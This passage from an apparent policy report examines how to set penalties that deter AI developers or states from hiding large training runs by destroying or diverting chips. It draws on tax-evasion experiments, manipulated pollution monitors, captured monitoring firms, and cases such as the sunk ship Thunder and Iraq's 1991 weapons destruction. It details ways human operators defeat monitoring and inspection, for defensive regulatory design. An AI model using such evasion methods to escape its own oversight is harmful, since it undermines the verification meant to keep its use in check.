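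The value of this use can be roughly estimated from the research budget. At $5 billion a quarter for research computing, a model that raised research productivity 10% above what the best lawful model allows would save $500 million a quarter. After subtracting the cost of the run, V would be about $300 million over three months and about $1.8 billion over a year. There is no good evidence for the 10% figure. If the company's survival depended on AI that improves AI, the value would be much higher than the savings on computing, though a prospectus is meant to interest investors in that possibility.

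### Three values for a company

These estimates support three values of V for a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP. The values cover a wide range because the size of the advantage and how long it lasts are both very uncertain.

| Case | V | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $200 million | The lead adds 5% to revenue for three months and then disappears, or the model modestly speeds up research for a quarter |
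| Middle | $2 billion | The company uses the model in-house for a year and research becomes 10% more productive, or sells it for three months as a lawful model |
| High | $10 billion | The model passes as lawful, and the limit holds rivals back for a year |

The high value is based on 20% more revenue for four quarters, followed by the same fading as before. That gives $8.5 billion at Anthropic's current size, and rounding up allows for some growth. A smaller company would have a lower V in every row because it has fewer customers and a smaller research budget to improve.

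The low value is well below the $900 million price of the new H100s needed for a 100-day run of this size, so an operator that expected to have to destroy them would not start. At the middle and high values, losing the chips would not be enough to deter the operator. The middle value is probably the most useful for setting general rules, but a penalty meant to deter the most tempted operator should start from the high value.

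### States

A government might want a hidden model for intelligence work, cyber operations or weapons research. None of these has a market price, so the table has no row for states. A state also loses much less from secrecy than a company does, since it does not need to sell the model and may get more use from it if nobody knows it exists.

Becker's rule compares a fine with a gain, so both must be in the same unit. That is difficult when the gain is a military advantage. If a government would not give up that advantage for any sum that others could make it pay, no fine would be large enough to deter it. Collecting the fine would also depend on the government's consent, or on assets that other countries hold.

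The best reply is that other countries can threaten to cut off a state's future computing power, which it values for the same reasons as the model. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at that rate, a state that holds 10% of it and loses all access to new chips would hold about 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. The threat also makes destroying chips a greater loss, because the state could not replace them. Wider trade sanctions could add to the penalty, though they also hurt the countries that impose them.

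The threat is weaker against a state that makes its own advanced chips or can smuggle them. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. The $3.2 billion gap would buy 64,000 H100s at $50,000 each, including each chip's share of the server, which is more than twice the number needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

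Another weakness is that the state's share of computing power would fall slowly, from 10% to 6.3% in six months, which is about as long as a lead in cybersecurity now lasts. A government that expected to need its advantage only once, in a crisis it saw coming, might accept that, but losing its chip supply would matter much more to one that expected to compete over many generations of models.

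## Experiments and field studies: how people respond to penalties when they can hide evidence

The penalty calculations so far assume that an operator compares the cost of hiding a run with the penalty it expects to escape. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratory experiments where students could steal or evade tax, and in field studies of taxpayers and of governments that measure their own air pollution. None of the subjects had to destroy anything expensive, so the results are a better guide to the direction of an operator's response than to its size.

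### Students who could pay to hide

In *The excess burden of tax evasion*, Bayer and Sutter (2009) ran an experiment in which tax evaders competed with tax inspectors. The 2004 working-paper version describes 240 students in Innsbruck who played in pairs for 20 rounds, one as the taxpayer and the other as the tax authority. In each round the taxpayer had an 80% chance of earning 1,000 Taler, the experiment's currency, and otherwise earned nothing. Taxpayers who earned the money could declare it and pay the tax, or declare zero and buy up to ten units of concealment at 20 Taler each. The authority saw the declaration but not the concealment, and could buy up to ten units of detection at 40 Taler each. If the taxpayer bought E units and the authority bought A, the chance of proving evasion was A/(A + E), so four units of detection against eight of concealment gave a one-in-three chance.

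Each pair played under one of two tax rates and one of two fines. The fine was a surcharge on top of the unpaid tax.

| Tax rate | Surcharge | Owed on detection (Taler) | Concealment predicted by theory (units) | Concealment evaders bought (units) | How often taxpayers with income evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 312.5 | 3 | 6.88 | 54% |
| 25% | 100% | 500 | 5 | 7.23 | 49% |
| 40% | 25% | 500 | 5 | 7.98 | 68% |
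| 40% | 100% | 800 | 8 | 8.01 | 63% |

In theory, the higher surcharge should have raised concealment by at least 60%. Concealment actually rose by 5% at the lower tax rate and by less than 1% at the higher one, and the surcharge's effect was not statistically significant. The higher tax rate did raise concealment significantly.

Evaders in both middle rows owed 500 Taler if detected, but those at the 40% rate had more to gain from evading (400 Taler against 250). They evaded more often and bought slightly more concealment. So these students seem to have responded to the possible gain and hardly at all to the possible loss.

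The design may have hidden some of the effect of the fine, though. At the higher tax rate, evaders bought the maximum of ten units of concealment in 42% to 52% of cases, and in those cases a larger fine could not make them buy more. At the lower rate and lower surcharge, they bought nearly twice as much concealment as would have earned them the most against the inspectors they faced, even before the fine went up. With only 30 pairs in each group, a modest effect could also easily have gone unnoticed.

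In the chip case, the surcharge corresponds to the run penalty F. The experiment weakens the objection that a high F drives operators to spend more on hiding. But it does not support relying on F, because the higher surcharge did not significantly reduce evasion either.

In *Legal Compliance and Detection Avoidance*, Bruttel, Friehe and Rehm (2025) let participants buy concealment at a fixed price. In their largest experiment, 228 students in Potsdam decided whether to take 50 points from another player. A thief had a 25% chance of paying a 100-point fine, and could lower that chance by one percentage point for every point spent, down to 5%. Each point spent therefore cut the expected fine by one point. A thief who cared only about the average result would have been indifferent between buying concealment and not, yet thieves spent about 11 points on average out of a possible 20.

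Students who called themselves risk-takers bought about as much concealment as everyone else, even though concealment works like insurance and should appeal more to cautious people. Something besides caution was probably involved, such as a dislike of being caught. Participants did see hiding as wrong, since they rated buying the maximum nearly as socially inappropriate as the theft.

The earlier formulas set the missing-chip penalty m at the point where destroying the chips just stops being worthwhile. If operators behave like these thieves, some would still destroy their chips at that point, so m needs a safety margin. The experiment can't show how large the margin should be, because it tested only one price for concealment. Neither this experiment nor Bayer and Sutter's penalized the act of hiding, so neither tested the main remedy proposed for missing chips.

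Bruttel and colleagues mainly studied whether it matters who receives the fine. An early experiment with 51 potential thieves suggested that they hid more when the fine went to the victim and chance alone decided who was investigated. The larger experiment, which varied only who received the money, found no significant difference on average. This is some reassurance for a regulator that wants to return penalties to operators as a rebate, although neither experiment tested one.

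### Larger fines or better odds of detection

A 10% chance of a 25-point fine, a 25% chance of a 10-point fine and a 50% chance of a 5-point fine all carry the same expected penalty of 2.5 points. In theory, risk-neutral people should treat them alike, and people who dislike risk should fear the large, rare fine most. It is still unclear whether real offenders respond more to the size of a fine or to the chance of paying it, and the studies below can't settle this because they do not hold the expected penalty fixed.

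The three fines carry the same expected penalty if offenders don't hide evidence, but they create different incentives to hide it. In the smaller of the two experiments, a thief paid 0.1 points to lower the chance of detection by one percentage point. This cut the expected penalty by 0.25 points with the 25-point fine, 0.1 with the 10-point fine and 0.05 with the 5-point fine. So hiding evidence gained the thief points under the largest fine and lost points under the smallest.

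This favours frequent inspection over large fines when an operator hides evidence piece by piece, such as by bribing one witness or falsifying one log. The choice matters less when an operator can remove all the evidence at once. If destroying every implicated chip reduced the chance of proof to zero, the operator would save 2.5 points under any of the three.

Outside the laboratory, drivers seem to respond to both the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* used traffic data from a series of experiments in the United States and Israel, and found that red-light running fell sharply when either increased. This is the clearest evidence in this section in favour of larger fines. One possible reason for the contrast with Innsbruck is that drivers can do little to hide the evidence after running a light.

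Penalties can also backfire. In an experiment reported in a preliminary draft by Strassmair (2007), students could steal from one another. On average, they stole more as the penalty and the chance of detection rose, except when both were very high. The draft relates this to evidence that small incentives can crowd out people's wish to behave well. A token fine for missing chips might have the same effect by making the loss seem like something a company can simply pay for. Companies are probably less motivated by a wish to behave well than the students were, but their engineers may not be.

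Larger fines can also make enforcers less willing to punish when it is unclear whether someone broke the law, which removes some of the deterrence. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) models this problem, which is close to Becker's worry about juries. Missing chips would often leave that kind of doubt, so a moderate charge that applies automatically avoids the problem better than a huge one that a tribunal has to choose to impose.

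In an experiment by Friehe, enforcers who chose a higher sanction also chose a higher chance of detection, but offenders' beliefs about detection barely changed with the sanction. A regulator that inspects often would therefore do better to publish how often it inspects than to rely on a large penalty to signal it.

### Income that somebody else reports

The most likely general lesson is that records held by someone else matter more than larger fines. The best evidence comes from *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), an experiment with more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Auditors thoroughly examined a random half of the filers and did not audit the rest. The following year, randomly chosen filers in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

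The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties, such as employers and banks, had already reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the filers reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties reported. So the Danes' honesty seems to have depended largely on whether they could get away with cheating.

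The chip equivalent of third-party reporting is a usage record sent to the verifier's server during the run. Destroying the chip afterwards then does little to hide the run, just as leaving a salary off a tax return does little to hide it when the tax office already knows about it.

Kleven and colleagues assigned audits and letters at random but could not assign who reported the income. Wages differ from business income in other ways, and people who want to evade tax may choose work that makes it easy. The experiment also did not vary the size of the fine. It is therefore much stronger evidence that outside records reduce evasion than that they do so better than fines.

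Bayer and Sutter describe a field experiment in Minnesota in which a random group of taxpayers received letters saying that the authorities would examine their returns closely. Low- and middle-income taxpayers then declared more tax than they otherwise would have, but high-income taxpayers declared less. The reason is unclear because the experimenters could not control how people understood the letter. But an AI developer with a legal department has more in common with the well-advised, high-income group, so a verifier should not assume that announcing more inspections will make such a company more open.

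### Monitors that go silent

Air pollution monitoring is a closer parallel to the missing chip. In the United States, state and local governments run the monitors that show whether their own air meets federal limits. Areas that exceed the limits face expensive requirements, so a local government benefits if its monitor misses the worst days. Each monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its required readings in a quarter. If it misses more, regulators label the area "unclassifiable" and in practice treat it as compliant unless the remaining readings suggest a violation.

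Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped collecting data when officials expected bad air. They inferred these expectations from public pollution alerts, which local agencies base on their own forecasts. Their first case was a monitor in Jersey City that recorded no data for 13 days in September 2013, its longest gap in a decade. The gap overlapped with a huge traffic jam that was later found to be political revenge. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed the gap on an equipment malfunction.

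Across 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, the monitor's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points from its usual 88% in the week around an alert. On the day of the alert and the day before, it fell by almost 29 points. To test whether the weekly difference could be due to chance, Mu and colleagues moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these reshuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

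Mu and colleagues then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was already violating the limits than if it was elsewhere in the same state. EPA officials suggested that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the pollution. The researchers answer that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks. The pattern is hard to explain innocently across whole clusters, but it does not prove that any single monitor was taken offline to hide pollution.

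A failure allowance for chips would have the same weakness as the 25% rule if the verifier only counted losses. The verifier should also check when losses happen, for example whether chips fail more often after periods of high power use that the operator has not explained. This would help against an operator that loses a few chips after each of many small violations, but not much against one that destroys everything once, because the Jersey City test needed 21 alerts and a single loss gives only one event to compare.

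Mu and colleagues also suggest filling the gaps instead of ignoring them. They used readings from other monitors up to 20 miles away to estimate the missing fine-particle readings, giving more weight to closer monitors. This worked for only 38.6% of the missing readings. At the suspicious monitors, estimated pollution was above the level of the annual limit on 23% of the missing days.

The method might work better for chips. The chips in an ordinary training run work in step on the same job, so a surviving chip's record would be a good guide to what the missing chips were doing. An operator could defeat this only by destroying every implicated chip, which it already has reason to do, given the earlier sampling arithmetic.

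A fixed timetable creates a different problem, because people can behave better only when they know they are being measured. Under federal rules, some places measure air quality only once every six days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air in these places was significantly worse on the days in between. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. Polluters made the record look good by polluting less on monitored days, without removing any data. Reading chips at random times, as Shavit proposes, would avoid this.

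### When the record keeper depends on the operator

Having a third party keep a record does not help if the operator can win that party over. In 2016, China's central government feared that cities were manipulating air quality data, so it transferred control of the monitors from city governments to six private firms. To try to keep the firms independent, it had each one cover cities in several provinces and paid for running the monitors itself.

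Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began to give other government contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The chance that a city had awarded its monitoring firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these contracts, the monitors showed cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. Reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, according to slides for the paper. In cities where this collusion occurred, it cancelled 65% to 130% of the improvement from the reform, by the paper's rough calculation. Cities also took less action against polluting companies near the monitors.

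The contracts were not assigned at random, so some other change in those cities at the same time could have affected the results. But Fisman and colleagues argue that the lack of random assignment probably makes their estimate too low, because a firm hoping for a contract might have started reporting cleaner air before it got one.

This is the strongest evidence that a third party's records are valuable only if the third party has no reason to please the operator. A Danish bank usually gains nothing by hiding a customer's interest income from the tax office, whereas a Chinese monitoring firm could gain a contract. A chip maker or cloud company that kept usage records would be more like the monitoring firm, because it would be reporting on its own customers. It would be safer to send the records straight to the verifier, or to bar the record keeper from other business with the operator. Fisman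 and colleagues know of no public discussion of why China did not impose such a ban, but suspect that it would have discouraged firms from bidding for the monitoring work.

The satellites also show the value of a second record that the operator can't influence. They were much less precise than the ground monitors but still revealed the gap. Power readings could provide a similar record for chips.

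### From small stakes to billions

The students in Innsbruck earned an average of €12.30 for a session of about 45 minutes, and a typical evader spent less than €0.20 on concealment in a round. A frontier AI developer would have billions of dollars at stake and would decide by committee, with lawyers and financial models, so its behaviour might fit the theory better than the students' did. A finance department is unlikely to overlook a 60% rise in what the company would owe if caught, so AI developers may not share the students' weak response to fines.

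It is less clear whether a committee would be more honest. In the Innsbruck experiment, evading tax always earned more on average than declaring income, but taxpayers with income still declared it between 32% and 51% of the time. Bayer and Sutter think moral scruples explain this better than caution does. In a company, any one person with scruples could object or go to the verifier. But each committee member may feel less responsible than a student deciding alone, and the company can choose who sits on the committee.

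The studies of American and Chinese governments are closer to the subject because they involve organisations with a lot at stake. They also show that decision-makers may care about something other than the organisation's penalty. In China, Fisman and colleagues found that the rise in contracts came from cities whose leaders were 57 or under and could still be promoted. They found no effect for leaders of 58 and over, who had nothing left to gain from cleaner figures. If AI companies work the same way, a fine that shareholders pay might not deter an executive whose bonus or reputation depends on the hidden model.

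The largest difference is the cost of hiding evidence. Switching off a monitor costs a local government almost nothing, and a city that awards a contract gets something useful in return. Destroying the chips from a large run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. An operator would therefore probably be less willing to destroy new chips than these studies suggest. The studies are a better guide to what it would do with old chips it was about to replace anyway.

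## Case reports: valuable equipment destroyed to remove evidence

Hiding evidence cost little in all of those studies, but ship's officers, drug smugglers and the government of Iraq have destroyed far more expensive property while investigators were closing in. None of these cases involves AI chips. The closest case involving them is a US prosecution over servers allegedly sent to China, in which the equipment went missing but kept working.

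### The *Thunder*

The *Thunder* was a 202-foot ship that spent years fishing without permission in Antarctic waters for toothfish, a valuable deep-sea species often sold as Chilean sea bass. In December 2013 Interpol, the international police organisation, issued a worldwide request for information about the ship. A year later Sea Shepherd, a conservation group, found the *Thunder* near Antarctica and followed it for 110 days. The chase ended on 6 April 2015, when the *Thunder* sank off São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state in West Africa.

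Urbina's *Storming the Thunder* values the ship at $5 million and cites an Interpol estimate that it had made over $76 million from illegal sales in ten years. The ship was therefore worth about 7% of that amount. Its hold was about a quarter full, so the officers also gave up part of a catch.

The captain radioed that the ship had hit something, possibly a cargo vessel. But Sea Shepherd's crews had seen no other vessel nearby, and someone had tied the cabin doors open instead of closing them to keep water out. A court in São Tomé convicted the captain and two engineers in October 2015. It found that they had sunk the ship on purpose because they feared capture, according to *African island nation convicts 3 crew of illegal fishing boat*, an Associated Press report carried by Fox News.

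Accounts of the sentence differ slightly. The Associated Press quoted the attorney general as saying that each man faced up to three years in prison or a fine of €5 million. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Interpol's Project Scale Is Changing the Game in Illegal Fishing* (2018) reports both prison terms and fines, with the fines totalling more than $17 million, which matches three fines of €5 million at the exchange rate then. São Tomé's constitutional court overturned the prison terms on appeal but left the fines in place. In 2018 the country was still working with Interpol and Spain to collect them.

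Van Weltzen (2017), in *São Tomé and Príncipe*, analysed the judgment of more than 300 pages and found that the crimes included pollution, recklessness and forgery, and had nothing to do with the fishing itself. INTERPOL therefore seems to have been wrong to describe the convictions as being for illegal fishing. The ship was not registered in São Tomé, and the country had not joined the relevant fishing treaties, so it would have struggled to punish the fishing even if the ship had stayed afloat. The court did record as a fact that the *Thunder* had fished for toothfish without permission. By sinking the ship in São Tomé's waters, the officers probably gave the court its clearest grounds for trying them.

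A lot of evidence survived. Three Sea Shepherd crew members boarded the sinking ship and spent 37 minutes collecting logbooks, charts, a laptop and a 200-pound fish. Another Sea Shepherd ship had already hauled 45 miles of the *Thunder*'s nets out of the Antarctic and taken some of them to the authorities in Mauritius. Fishing crews modify their nets in distinctive ways, so investigators could use them almost like a fingerprint. Interpol also helped the local police interview the about 40 people who had been aboard. Urbina reports that officials still thought the loss of the remaining fish, computers and records made prosecution harder.

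The owner, who was not on board, had hidden behind shell companies. Sea Shepherd's *Pirate Fishing Tycoon Hit with €8.2 Million Fine in Spain* (2018) says Spain identified the owner from items saved from the ship, raids on fishing businesses and the work of two Norwegian journalists. The penalties included a 12-year fishing ban. SeafoodSource's *Spain levies sanctions against IUU fishing firms* adds that the fines covered a second ship, the *Tchaw*.

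The *Kunlun*, *Yongding* and *Songhua* offer a rough comparison. They poached toothfish in the same waters, but their owners did not sink them. Investigators recovered the *Kunlun*'s hard drives and 181 tons of its catch, which DNA tests identified as toothfish. Spain fined the owners and their associates €16.75 million. Fiskerforum lists a fourth ship, the *Tiantai*, in the same case, so the fines came to about €4.2 million per ship, compared with about €4.1 million per ship for the *Thunder* and the *Tchaw*. Two cases can't establish much, and Spain fined people and companies, not ships. But there is no sign that sinking the *Thunder* saved its owner any money.

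The owner also filed an insurance claim for the ship, but the insurer refused to pay, according to a Slate article reposted by COLTO, an association of legal toothfish operators. If the insurer had paid, the sinking would have cost the owner almost nothing. A regulator that lets AI companies insure their chips against unexplained loss should probably require insurers to tell the verifier about every claim.

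Spain changed its fisheries law in December 2014, four months before the *Thunder* sank, to close gaps that had let its citizens profit from poaching abroad. The case did not lead directly to a new law on destroying evidence. Spain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (2019) says the 2014 reform made possible the investigations that produced €32 million in fines. But Sea Shepherd puts the *Thunder*'s profits at €50 million, about six times the fine in the owner's case. The group had chased the ship and wanted harsher punishment, so its estimate may be high, but even half that amount would be about three times the fine.

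### Drug-carrying semi-submersibles

Traffickers carry cocaine in self-propelled semi-submersibles, small boats that travel with most of the hull under water. In *New Law Would Help Drug Enforcement, Coast Guard Officer Says* (2008), Commander Cameron Naron of the US Coast Guard described these boats as designed to sink themselves when detected. The Coast Guard would then have to rescue the crew, often without recovering any drugs to use as evidence in court.

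A law article by Wilson begins with a 2007 case in which four men sank their boat as a Coast Guard team approached, but eleven bales of cocaine did not sink with it. Wilson values the cocaine at more than $350 million. This figure appears to cover the whole load of nearly six tons, since it works out to roughly $64,000 per kilogram. The boat was much cheaper. Estimates from that period usually put the cost of building one at $1 million to $2 million.

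Sinking the cocaine made sense for the crews, who were usually hired hands and did not own it. Under US law, a conviction for trafficking that much cocaine normally carries at least ten years in prison. If the cocaine sank, they could expect to go home. The traffickers lost cocaine worth hundreds of millions of dollars at street prices, but the Coast Guard would have seized it anyway.

The US Congress changed this in October 2008 with the Drug Trafficking Vessel Interdiction Act of 2008. The Act made it a crime to knowingly operate or travel in a submersible or semi-submersible boat if

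- the boat has no nationality, meaning that no country has registered it,
- it has travelled beyond the territorial waters of a single country, and
- the person intends to evade detection.

None of these conditions involves drugs, so prosecutors can prove the offence with video of the boat and testimony from the officers who found it, even if the boat and its cargo have sunk. The U.S. Congress set the maximum sentence at 15 years and listed features that can count as initial evidence of intent to evade detection, such as a low profile in the water or a failure to stop when ordered. Someone with an honest reason for using such a boat can avoid conviction by proving, for example, that a country had lawfully registered it or that it was using a working tracking system.

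The courts accepted the new offence. In 2011, Judge Martin wrote the opinion rejecting a claim by four men that the Act was unconstitutional. They had pleaded guilty under it and been given 108 months each. Their nine-year sentences were close to the ten-year minimum for trafficking, but a trafficking sentence can be much longer. Sinking the cargo therefore no longer saved a crew from prison, though it might still shorten their sentence. The Act came close to meeting the earlier standard that hiding an offence should never leave an offender better off than admitting it, but may have fallen slightly short.

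The Act mainly fixed a problem of proof, and its effect on trafficking is less clear. Traffickers still build these boats, and the people who organise the shipments are rarely on board.

A similar law for AI chips could make it an offence to be unable to produce a registered chip, so that prosecutors would not need to prove what the chip had computed. But large data centres lose chips to ordinary faults all the time, whereas very few honest people need an unregistered boat that is hard to see. A criminal offence would therefore better suit acts that honest operators have no reason to commit, such as scrapping working chips without telling the verifier, while the missing-chip penalty is better suited to chips that break.

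### Iraq in 1991

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to surrender them for destruction under international supervision. Iraq declared only some. That July it secretly destroyed many of the rest, along with records that could have shown how much it had made.

Iraq lost little by destroying the weapons, since it would have had to give them up anyway. Destroying them protected knowledge of its programmes, including a biological weapons programme that it denied having. Inspectors who saw the weapons would have learned much more about the factories, suppliers and scientists behind them.

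The Security Council tightened the rules within weeks, before it knew the extent of what Iraq had done. Resolution 707 of August 1991 demanded that Iraq stop moving or destroying any relevant material without notifying the inspectors and getting their consent. From then on, any secret destruction was itself a violation. Iraq admitted to the July destruction in March 1992, but didn't admit to producing biological weapons until July 1995. The next month, the official who had run the weapons programmes defected, and Iraq handed over a large store of hidden documents.

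UN inspectors' success varied widely by weapon. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 85 missiles of a type it had bought from the Soviet Union. Inspectors dug up and analysed the remains and accounted for 83 of the missiles. They also had a reliable starting figure, because they knew Iraq had imported 819 such missiles.

UN inspectors could not confirm how much anthrax Iraq had destroyed. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared about 8,500 litres and claimed to have destroyed it all in the summer of 1991, but had given no convincing evidence of this. Iraq offered to test the soil where it said it had poured the liquid away. Blix replied the following month that he was not very hopeful of working out quantities so many years later, and that the inspectors still needed documents and testimony from the people involved.

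An inspector who finds the remains of a registered chip can show that it no longer exists, as UN inspectors did with the missiles. But the remains don't show what the chip computed, so the inspector can rule out a secret sale but not a hidden training run.

Iraq's claims turned out to be largely true. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The group could not document that the destruction had been complete, even though it could search freely and question captured officials.

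This lack of proof did Iraq great harm. Resolution 687 made lifting the ban on Iraqi exports conditional on disarmament, and the Security Council kept sanctions in place until May 2003. Estimates of Iraq's lost oil revenue commonly exceed $100 billion. The missing weapons were also central to the American and British case for the invasion that removed Iraq's government.

The events of July 1991 were only one cause of this. Iraq continued to obstruct inspectors for years, and some governments had other reasons for keeping the sanctions. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. This gave Iraq less reason to tell the truth. The Survey Group also found that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still have such weapons.

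A state that destroys evidence first and explains later may therefore be unable to clear itself. Yet the threat of heavy losses did not make Iraq explain itself quickly. For a treaty on AI chips, Iraq's case supports allowing only certified destruction and deciding in advance what a state must do to make up for an unexplained loss, such as accepting continuous monitoring of its other data centres for several years. A penalty with no clear end gives the state little reason to cooperate and leaves other countries arguing about when to lift it.

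### Servers diverted to China

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips to China without a licence, a case of diversion rather than destruction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company that claimed to be the final user bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought, so the value of what reached China may be lower.

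The server maker was widely believed to be Super Micro, a Californian company. It is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three people. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, the indictment describes a US Commerce Department officer being shown fake equipment during an inspection. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China.

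The case is still open. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court.

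The three charges announced in March carry maximum prison terms of 20, 5 and 5 years for each defendant. The announcement did not specify a fine or the sentences prosecutors would seek. At the earlier figure of $50,000 per chip for a complete server, the $2.5 billion involved would buy about 50,000 H100s, more than a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. The actual number of chips was probably lower because some of the servers had newer, more expensive ones.

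Unlike destroying chips, diverting them earns the seller money and leaves the chips working for someone else. The case therefore provides very little evidence about whether an operator would accept the loss of thousands of chips. If the allegations about Liaw and Chang are also true, it is better evidence that people will deceive inspectors when billions of dollars of AI hardware are involved. Because chips reported lost may have been sold, a verifier should ask to see the remains.

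Prosecutors also cite surveillance footage and messages between the people involved, evidence that did not depend on finding the servers. As with the *Thunder*, many people had to take part, and each of them left traces.

### Property the owner was about to lose

In the three cases of destruction, the people who destroyed the property would probably not have been able to keep it or its value.

| Case | What was destroyed | Who decided | Likely fate of the property otherwise | What investigators could still prove |
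|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thunder* | A $5 million ship and part of a catch | Its officers, perhaps on the owner's orders | Seizure in port | Illegal fishing, deliberate sinking and, later, who owned the ship |
| Semi-submersibles | A boat costing perhaps $1–2 million and, in the 2007 case, most of a load worth about $350 million | A hired crew | Seizure at sea | Often nothing before 2008; since then, that the crew operated the boat |
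| Iraq | Weapons with no market price, and records | The government | Destruction under UN supervision | The fate of nearly all the missiles, but not the quantity of anthrax |

These cases are therefore weak evidence that an operator would destroy chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars if it could otherwise keep them, but much better evidence of how an operator would act if it expected to lose its chips anyway.

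This matters for a regulator that plans to confiscate chips used in a hidden run. The earlier model assumed that an operator that left its chips intact would keep them. If it loses them whenever the verifier proves the run, destroying N chips is the better choice when

[q(0) − q(N)] × F > (1 − q(0)) × kN + L(N).

If the regulator confiscates the chips of an operator it catches, destroying them loses the operator their value, kN, only if it would otherwise have got away with the run. Suppose an operator has 20,000 chips worth $40,000 each and a 95% chance of being caught if it leaves them intact. Without confiscation, destroying the chips costs it $800 million. With confiscation, the expected cost is only $40 million, because the operator would probably have lost the chips anyway. To restore the original deterrent, the regulator would have to add $38,000 to the penalty for each missing chip.

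A simpler solution is to let operators keep any chips they hand over in readable condition, and to punish the hidden run in other ways. A regulator might still want to confiscate chips to stop a dangerous operator from training more models. If so, the regulator should seize them before the operator knows it is under suspicion, or at least guard the site.

The semi-submersibles also show that the person who destroys property may not be the one who bears the loss. The model treats the operator as a single decision-maker, but a manager might destroy $800 million of the company's chips to avoid prison for a hidden run, and personally lose no more than a job. The 2008 Act dealt with the same problem by making the crew personally liable for something they could not hide by sinking the boat. Companies could also make it harder for one person to act alone, for instance by requiring several departments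 to approve any removal of chips from a data centre.

### Cases that never come to light

Successful concealment leaves no report, so the public record makes destruction look less effective than it is. Suppose 100 operators destroy evidence, 90 pass it off as an accident, and prosecutors convict the other 10. Someone who studied only the convictions would conclude that concealment always fails. The sinking of the *Thunder* might easily have passed for an accident if two Sea Shepherd ships had not been following it since December and seen that there was no cargo vessel for it to hit.

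The strength of the bias varies between cases. The Coast Guard saw crews sink their boats even when it couldn't prosecute them, so officials knew about many of the attempts to destroy evidence that succeeded, as well as those that failed. Their experience suggests that destruction worked well enough to persuade Congress to create a new offence. In another exception, Iraq itself revealed the destruction when it wanted credit for having disarmed.

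Cases also become public more often when they involve a dramatic chase, a large sum or a hostile government. A company that scrapped a few hundred old servers before an audit would attract much less attention, although this kind of case may be more likely. A verifier that recorded every large loss, including those it accepted as accidents, could look for suspicious patterns like those at the American air monitors.

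## Laws and draft agreements: present penalties against the size that would deter

None of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States makes a developer pay for a chip it cannot show it still has. As of December 2026, a developer can be fined for false reports and missing documents, and US law punishes people who destroy evidence in some federal investigations. Only the EU's fines come close to what a hidden run could be worth, but EU regulators do not inspect chips.

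### Fines under the AI laws

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and its technical documentation must include the amount of computation used for training. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking these duties, giving it false or incomplete information, or refusing it access to a model. These rules do not cover the chips themselves, so a provider that lost 13,000 of them would not have to report it, though it could be fined for lying if the Commission asked how it had trained a model.

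The Act bases its 3% maximum fine on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's turnover was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $5.6 billion over a full year, so its maximum fine in 2026 would be about $170 million. Its $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would be $68 billion over a full year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion, the same as the middle value of a hidden run. A company growing this fast could do a run worth far more than the largest fine it could face at the time. A start-up with a big cluster and hardly any customers might owe no more than €15 million.

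The Commission can also order a model off the EU market, which adds the lost European income to F. Its power over a model that never reaches the market is less clear. The Act does not apply to research and development before a provider releases a model, so an operator that used a hidden model only for its own research could argue that the model was exempt.

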